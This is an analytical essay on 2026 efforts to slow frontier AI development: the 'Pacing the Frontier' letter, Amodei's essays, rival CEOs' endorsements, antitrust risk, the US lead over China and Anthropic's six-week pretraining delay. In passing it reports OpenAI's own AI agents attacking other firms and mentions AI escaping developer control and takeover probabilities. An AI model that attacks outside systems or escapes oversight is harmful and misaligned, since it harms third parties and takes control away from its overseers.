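The timing fits, but others were pushing in the same direction. In the autumn of 2023 the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. OpenAI's framework followed that December, and Google DeepMind's appeared in May 2024, four days before companies promised at the Seoul summit to write such frameworks. Anthropic probably influenced the form of these frameworks, since it had published the first one and competitors needed a model. It is much less certain that Anthropic caused them to have frameworks at all.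 Amodei's story about recruits is direct evidence of a mechanism, but he heads the company and doesn't say which practices its rivals changed.

If rivals do copy Anthropic, a pause might have influenced them as well, and withdrawing the promise might lead them to withdraw theirs, as GovAI fears. If they don't, Anthropic has less reason to think that staying at the front makes the industry safer. It can't easily justify building powerful models by claiming strong influence over rivals while also claiming that its influence is too weak to make a pause worthwhile.

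The most plausible resolution is that rivals copy some safety measures and not others. A written framework is a small burden. A filter for questions about weapons is a somewhat larger one, but it protects a company from scandal. A pause could make a company fall behind in the race, and rivals who gain from it have strong reason not to pause too. This matches what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom found about treaties, so a record of copied frameworks is poor evidence about whether anyone would have copied a pause.

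Amodei also accepts that, although the race to the top works better for the leading company, being ahead speeds up the whole field. A careful leader can therefore improve its rivals' safeguards while leaving everyone less time to build them. Amodei says the theory still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. If that is right, a company that fell behind because it paused would lose only some of its influence, and the people it was trying to persuade would have seen it make a sacrifice.

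## The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI development

Five months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally, employees of several AI companies asked for the means to coordinate a slowdown. In September 2026 the heads of four leading developers publicly agreed that AI was advancing too fast, but their own commitments were much more modest.

### A request for tools

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Pacing means deliberately slowing AI capability gains without stopping them. The employees wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical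 and governance tools" that pacing would need, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as a way to slow development if that becomes necessary.

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count from the first evening, when about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's had signed. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz noted that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously absent.

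The signatories expected non-compliance, writing that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. That pressure would be an objection to a call for immediate restraint, but it is a reason to build the tools, because rivals are unlikely to trust a deal that nobody can check. A company can also keep racing while other people build the tools. Suppose the company head thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that they would lead all three companies to hold back. By her opening figures, the tools would still lower the expected risk by 0.45 percentage points, and she would give up almost nothing.

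She doesn't need to know which game she is playing either. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma because any lab that slows alone risks defeat, but that is also true in an assurance game. The tools could reassure her rivals in an assurance game, and in a prisoner's dilemma they could show who was cheating so that the others could respond.

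The request depends on the US government, and it may not be technically possible to meet in full. In September, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment described the science of verification as nascent and said it was not yet clear what was possible or what would be most useful (Leicht and Singer 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). The dependence on government and the technical uncertainty are both reasons to start early.

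Because the letter asked for so little, people could sign it for very different reasons. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent not to have a plan. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused the signatories of playing down the danger. He thought the public could take "emerging risks" to mean models that break into other companies' computers, when some signatories meant human extinction. Endorsing a second choice can hide a stronger view in this way. Carroll avoided this by publishing his stronger view alongside his signature, but a reader who saw only the letter would not know how many others shared it.

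### Whose compliance each step needs

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he went further than the letter and called for slower progress now. He did not want companies to stop training models. He wanted them to take enough time to make each one safe, with outsiders confirming that they had. Amodei set out three steps, which need cooperation from progressively more reluctant parties:

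| Step | Who has to cooperate | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators inside each company | One company and its evaluators | To do it whatever rivals do |
| Shared safety standards and limits on speed | Rival companies in democracies, with government help | Nothing by itself |
| International coordination | The governments of China and other authoritarian states | Nothing by itself |

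Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. They check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic has since started working with some embedded evaluators. This step is useful even if a rival is careless, because the evaluators can still find problems at Anthropic. It also prepares for the second step, because a company can rely on a rival's promise to go slowly only if somebody can see what the rival is doing.

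For the second step, companies would first have to agree on what going slowly means. Anton Leicht, Singer's colleague, said they could limit what models can do, the computing power used to develop them, or how a company divides its resources between new and existing models. A limit on capabilities would let a company spend as much as it liked until it approached the limit, while a company with limited computing power could keep improving its methods. Leicht said the rest of the industry had not yet engaged much with the details of Amodei's proposal.

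Leicht also warned that if one major developer refused to join, the world would face "almost as much risk". This applies more to weakest-link goods, such as keeping a dangerous ability from attackers, than to accidents. A slowdown by four companies out of five could still reduce accidents.

### What the company heads promised

Company heads had already said they would accept restraint if everyone else did. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, told Bloomberg in Davos that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 29 July Altman said he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow AI development as models grew more powerful, "which I think is in everyone's interest".

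These statements carried little risk for the speakers, who were unlikely to have to do anything because nobody expected every company and country to pause. The statements were still useful, because a government considering a rule for everyone learns that several of the companies it would regulate say they would accept one. They also make it harder to dismiss such a rule as an attack on the industry.

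Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, describes how quickly the others responded to Amodei's essay. Within nine hours of its publication, the heads of three rivals had endorsed it:

| | What he said | What he promised that day |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | "Dario is right" | Nothing |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Access for outside evaluators |
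| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The essay "points towards the right path forward" | Nothing |

*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports Altman's promise. Altman had also told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Staying private may spare OpenAI some pressure from shareholders, but it does not limit how fast the company develops AI. Musk had signed the 2023 letter and announced his own AI company less than four months later, so rivals have some reason to wait and see what he does. He also had a commercial link to Anthropic, which rents a great deal of data centre capacity from his company.

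The headline about hitting the brakes was premature. All four men endorsed a slower pace and two promised to let evaluators in, but none promised to slow down. Their public agreement could start the kind of cascade Granovetter described, but each could still wait for the others to act, and none had said what he would do before they did. At the end of the month, their companies also signed the White House accord, which calls for audits but not a slower pace.

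### "If you don't, we'll know"

That night David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that the calls were "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that suit the companies. Sacks told them that they were the frontier, and that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He thought they should stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and for a system of official approval. In his view, product liability, which lets people sue for harm that a product causes, already gave them a reason to be careful.

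Sacks had found a weakness in the companies' position. A company that says it wants to slow down, but carries on as before until a law forces everyone to stop, behaves just as a bluffing company would. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Slower progress could protect a company that is already ahead. Voluntary restraint would be evidence that such a company meant what it said, because it would require a sacrifice.

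But failing the test would not prove that a company was insincere. In an assurance game, a company that honestly prefers joint restraint will still race if it expects its rivals to. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives an example. Suppose AI has about an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but only 60 per cent if somebody else does. If Anthropic stopped and a rival took its place, the chance would fall by 20 points. Anthropic could believe this and still sincerely want everyone to slow down. The weak point is the 20-point gap, since any company can convince itself that it is more careful than its rivals.

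Sacks's own advice was also hard to follow. He told the companies to agree not to build superintelligence, but objected to the legal waiver they might need to make such an agreement. He and others warned the same day that a slowdown would let China catch up. He also said that fears about AI were "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Since someone who thinks that the danger is exaggerated and that delay helps China has no obvious reason to want a slowdown, his post makes more sense as a test of the companies' honesty than as a proposal.

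Amodei replied to the point about liability in his second essay, published on 30 November. He wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, but rejects the idea that "liability is enough alone" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz agrees, because the incentives don't match the danger. A company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it equally from a disaster that costs its entire value and one that costs ten times as much. Amodei wants a law requiring risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators at every frontier company, along with limits on how fast companies improve their models. He also started to meet part of Sacks's challenge by delaying a training run.

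### The legal risk of agreeing in public

Felstead (2026) had warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. In general, an American company may decide on its own to sell less or develop products more slowly, but competitors may not agree to do so, because customers usually lose when rivals stop competing.

On 18 September, six days after the essay, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers allege that the company heads' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Their evidence looks weak if it consists only of public statements, because people can share an opinion without making a deal, and the statements set no common limit or date.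 Even so, the companies have to defend themselves, and their lawyers may advise them to say less in future.

This legal risk depends on how the company head words her commitment. "We will hold back regardless" is the safest, because she has made the decision alone. "There should be a law" is also fairly safe, since American law generally protects companies that jointly petition the government, even for rules that would limit competition. "We will if they do" is probably the riskiest, because a court could read it as an offer to her competitors. Yet a conditional commitment is often the best choice for a company that expects others to refuse. Antitrust law therefore discourages the promise that would best protect companies against non-compliance, and encourages them to act alone or wait for a law.

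Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both can be right, because OpenAI can invite evaluators in or delay its own model without anyone's permission, but it would be unwise to agree privately with Anthropic on a shared limit to the speed of development. According to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered its question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies to exchange safety findings, but a joint limit on development would probably need a law, or at least close government supervision.

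Leicht noted that some people think the president could also use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating, and that Trump had shown no interest in a slowdown. A company head who expects her own government to oppose a joint pause has to count that opposition as another kind of non-compliance, which is harder to overcome than a rival's reluctance.

### Slowing by the length of a lead

Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because otherwise Chinese projects that haven't slowed down will overtake them. He fears that those projects would take risks that American companies avoid, and that even if the technology worked as intended, China could use it to dominate democracies militarily.

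Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and Chinese companies keep up their present speed. If the Americans stopped completely, China would draw level after nine months. If they worked at half speed, China would catch up after 18 months, by which time the Americans would have made nine months' worth of progress and so delayed their work by nine months. At three-quarters speed, China would catch up after 36 months, and the delay would again be nine months. On these assumptions, the lead allows nine months of delay in total, and a gentler slowdown spreads that delay over a longer period.

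The American lead over China may be too short for the slowdown Amodei wants. He thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, but he also writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By his figures, a slowdown among democracies alone would gain at most a year, the low end of what he hopes for. Gaining more would require a longer lead or Chinese restraint.

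Amodei wants to lengthen the lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. This would help with the second step but might make the third harder. China's foreign ministry dismissed his warnings as "fearmongering". A policy adviser made a similar criticism in a letter to The Straits Times, a Singaporean newspaper, arguing that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger" (*Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, 2026). The letter cites research in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, though officials may react differently. Beijing would probably object to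 the chip controls even if Amodei described them politely.

An American slowdown may itself slow China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that Chinese companies learn from American models by distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs) and could also steal models or methods. With less to copy, they would progress more slowly too. If China dropped to 80 per cent of its usual speed when the Americans worked at half speed, it would need 30 months instead of 18 to close a nine-month gap, and the Americans would gain 15 months instead of nine. Nobody knows how much China would slow, but any such effect would make Amodei's limit too strict.

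The American lead is hard to measure. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities Amodei means, and how a small advantage in one model would become military domination. China might have more AI in its factories while America has the model that is better at mathematics. Bauschard also warns that a huge American lead could tempt Beijing to act before it was too late, for example against Taiwan. If so, the lead has dangers of its own, and giving up some of it for safety would do less harm than Amodei suggests.

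### Pausing first

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project proposes that American developers start by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, a step that Amodei rules out. They would do this partly to buy time and partly to show China that they are serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down by other means.

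This is Osgood's idea of answering a rival's suspicion with a peaceful first move, but with a large first move. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, and he thinks developers can reduce the risks to a very low level by making the right choices. Lifland expects the necessary safety work to take many years. The United States does not have a lead that long, so he thinks it probably needs China's agreement.

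The two sides therefore differ less about whether China will comply than about what happens if it doesn't. If American companies need only one extra year of safety work, they can almost ignore China's refusal. If they need five, that refusal is decisive, and even a small chance of changing it is very valuable. As an illustration, the AI Futures Project supposes that racing at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that careful regulation that kept the United States ahead of China might reduce this to around 40 per cent. These numbers are guesses, but anyone who finds them plausible will not be satisfied with using the American lead for safety work.

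Pausing first would use up part of the United States' lead now, when it helps safety researchers least, in the hope that this is the best time for diplomacy. The project itself argues that slowing down is most valuable late in the race, when the danger is greater and researchers have smarter AI to help them with safety. If the United States is nine months ahead and pauses for four months of talks, it would have about five months of its lead left for the dangerous period.

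China would also have a reason to prolong the talks, since it would be catching up while they lasted. The negotiators at Geneva held 353 sessions in three years without agreeing on a test ban. Slow talks don't prove that a government is determined to race, so American officials could find it hard to tell when Lifland's condition for resuming had been met. The United States could make this easier by pausing for three months and extending the pause only if China had by then taken a step that outsiders could check, such as opening its largest data centres to inspectors. Eisenhower's 1958 offer was similar, guaranteeing a one-year pause in testing and making any extension depend on progress.

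The project has also suggested a less drastic response to Chinese behaviour. The US government would set a maximum level of risk for each company, starting at the level America could achieve by itself. It would tighten the limit if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China accelerated. Unlike an all-or-nothing pause, this gives China something in return for partial compliance. But a Chinese sprint would also make American companies less careful, so the policy would build a race to the bottom into regulation.

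### What Washington and Beijing have said

The US and Chinese governments have moved a little closer since September, but they have not moved towards pacing. After a state visit that month, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline requires very little trust, and it is useful even if both sides keep racing, because each would want to know quickly whether an attack on its computers came from the other government or from an AI system that had escaped its developer's control.

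Trump met President Xi Jinping again in November, in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details. The Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described a more specific agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

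These are vague endorsements. Neither government said how fast companies should go, what would count as losing control or how anyone would check, so a country could race ahead and still claim to be keeping its AI under human control. The statements do make it harder for either government to dismiss the subject, as Beijing had in September. Singer suggested at the time that China's reaction reflected its rivalry with the United States more than a settled view, and that it might change if Chinese companies saw alarming behaviour in their own models. If Singer is right, evidence that does not exist yet could change China's position, which is a reason to prepare the means of verification before that evidence appears.

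### A six-week delay

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

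The AI Futures Project put the effect much lower. According to Lifland, in its forecasting model the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, with a wide range of results, although he thinks this median is a slight underestimate. The model simulates how AI speeds up AI research, using the forecasters' own estimates of quantities that nobody can measure well. The figure is small mainly because Anthropic delayed one training run and did not stop its other research. Its staff can spend the six weeks improving their methods with help from existing models, so the January run should be better than one started in November would have been.

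| Measure, as modelled by the AI Futures Project | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| New models wait 14 days before helping with AI research | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates that research |
| New models wait 60 to 90 days | About 2 months until AI fully automates that research |

The 14-day wait is another of Anthropic's voluntary measures, while Amodei has suggested the longer one as a law. A waiting period does more because it applies again to each new model and interrupts AI's help in building its successor. But the last two estimates depend on the rule lasting throughout the period of rapid progress, and Anthropic has adopted the shorter wait only as an experiment.

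The delay therefore does little to slow development. It could still be useful, because the forecasters estimated when dangerous capabilities will arrive, not how well protected they will be. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the benefit could be considerable even if the model arrives on nearly the same day.

The same estimate also weakens the case that the delay matters more as a signal than as a slowdown. If six weeks without pretraining sets Anthropic back by three days, a company bent on racing could easily accept the same delay in exchange for public praise and a friendlier Congress. If Amodei is right that the delay is a real sacrifice, it is a better signal and also slows development more. Anthropic may lose more in sales than in capabilities if customers have to wait for a new product, and rivals would notice that loss.

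They would also have to believe that the delay was real. One reader on the website LessWrong wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. The embedded evaluators can see Anthropic's plans and records, so the signal would be considerably stronger if they publicly confirmed that the company had been ready to start in November.

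No rival was known to have postponed a training run in response by 5 December, though only five days had passed. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI also wants to pace development, which is another endorsement. But OpenAI had already taken some action. Altman said in July that an attack by the company's own AI agents on other firms had forced it to pause training. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August over cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic was saying that its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed its planned safeguards.

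OpenAI slowed down after finding a specific problem, while Anthropic did so without one. Anthropic's delay is therefore better evidence that a company will accept some restraint before it is forced to. OpenAI's delay shows that a company can stop for a while and remain near the front. Both had described competition as the obstacle to slowing down, yet both slowed down a little without making the decision depend on a rival. It is still unknown how much further either could go alone, because neither has tried a delay long enough for a rival to overtake it.
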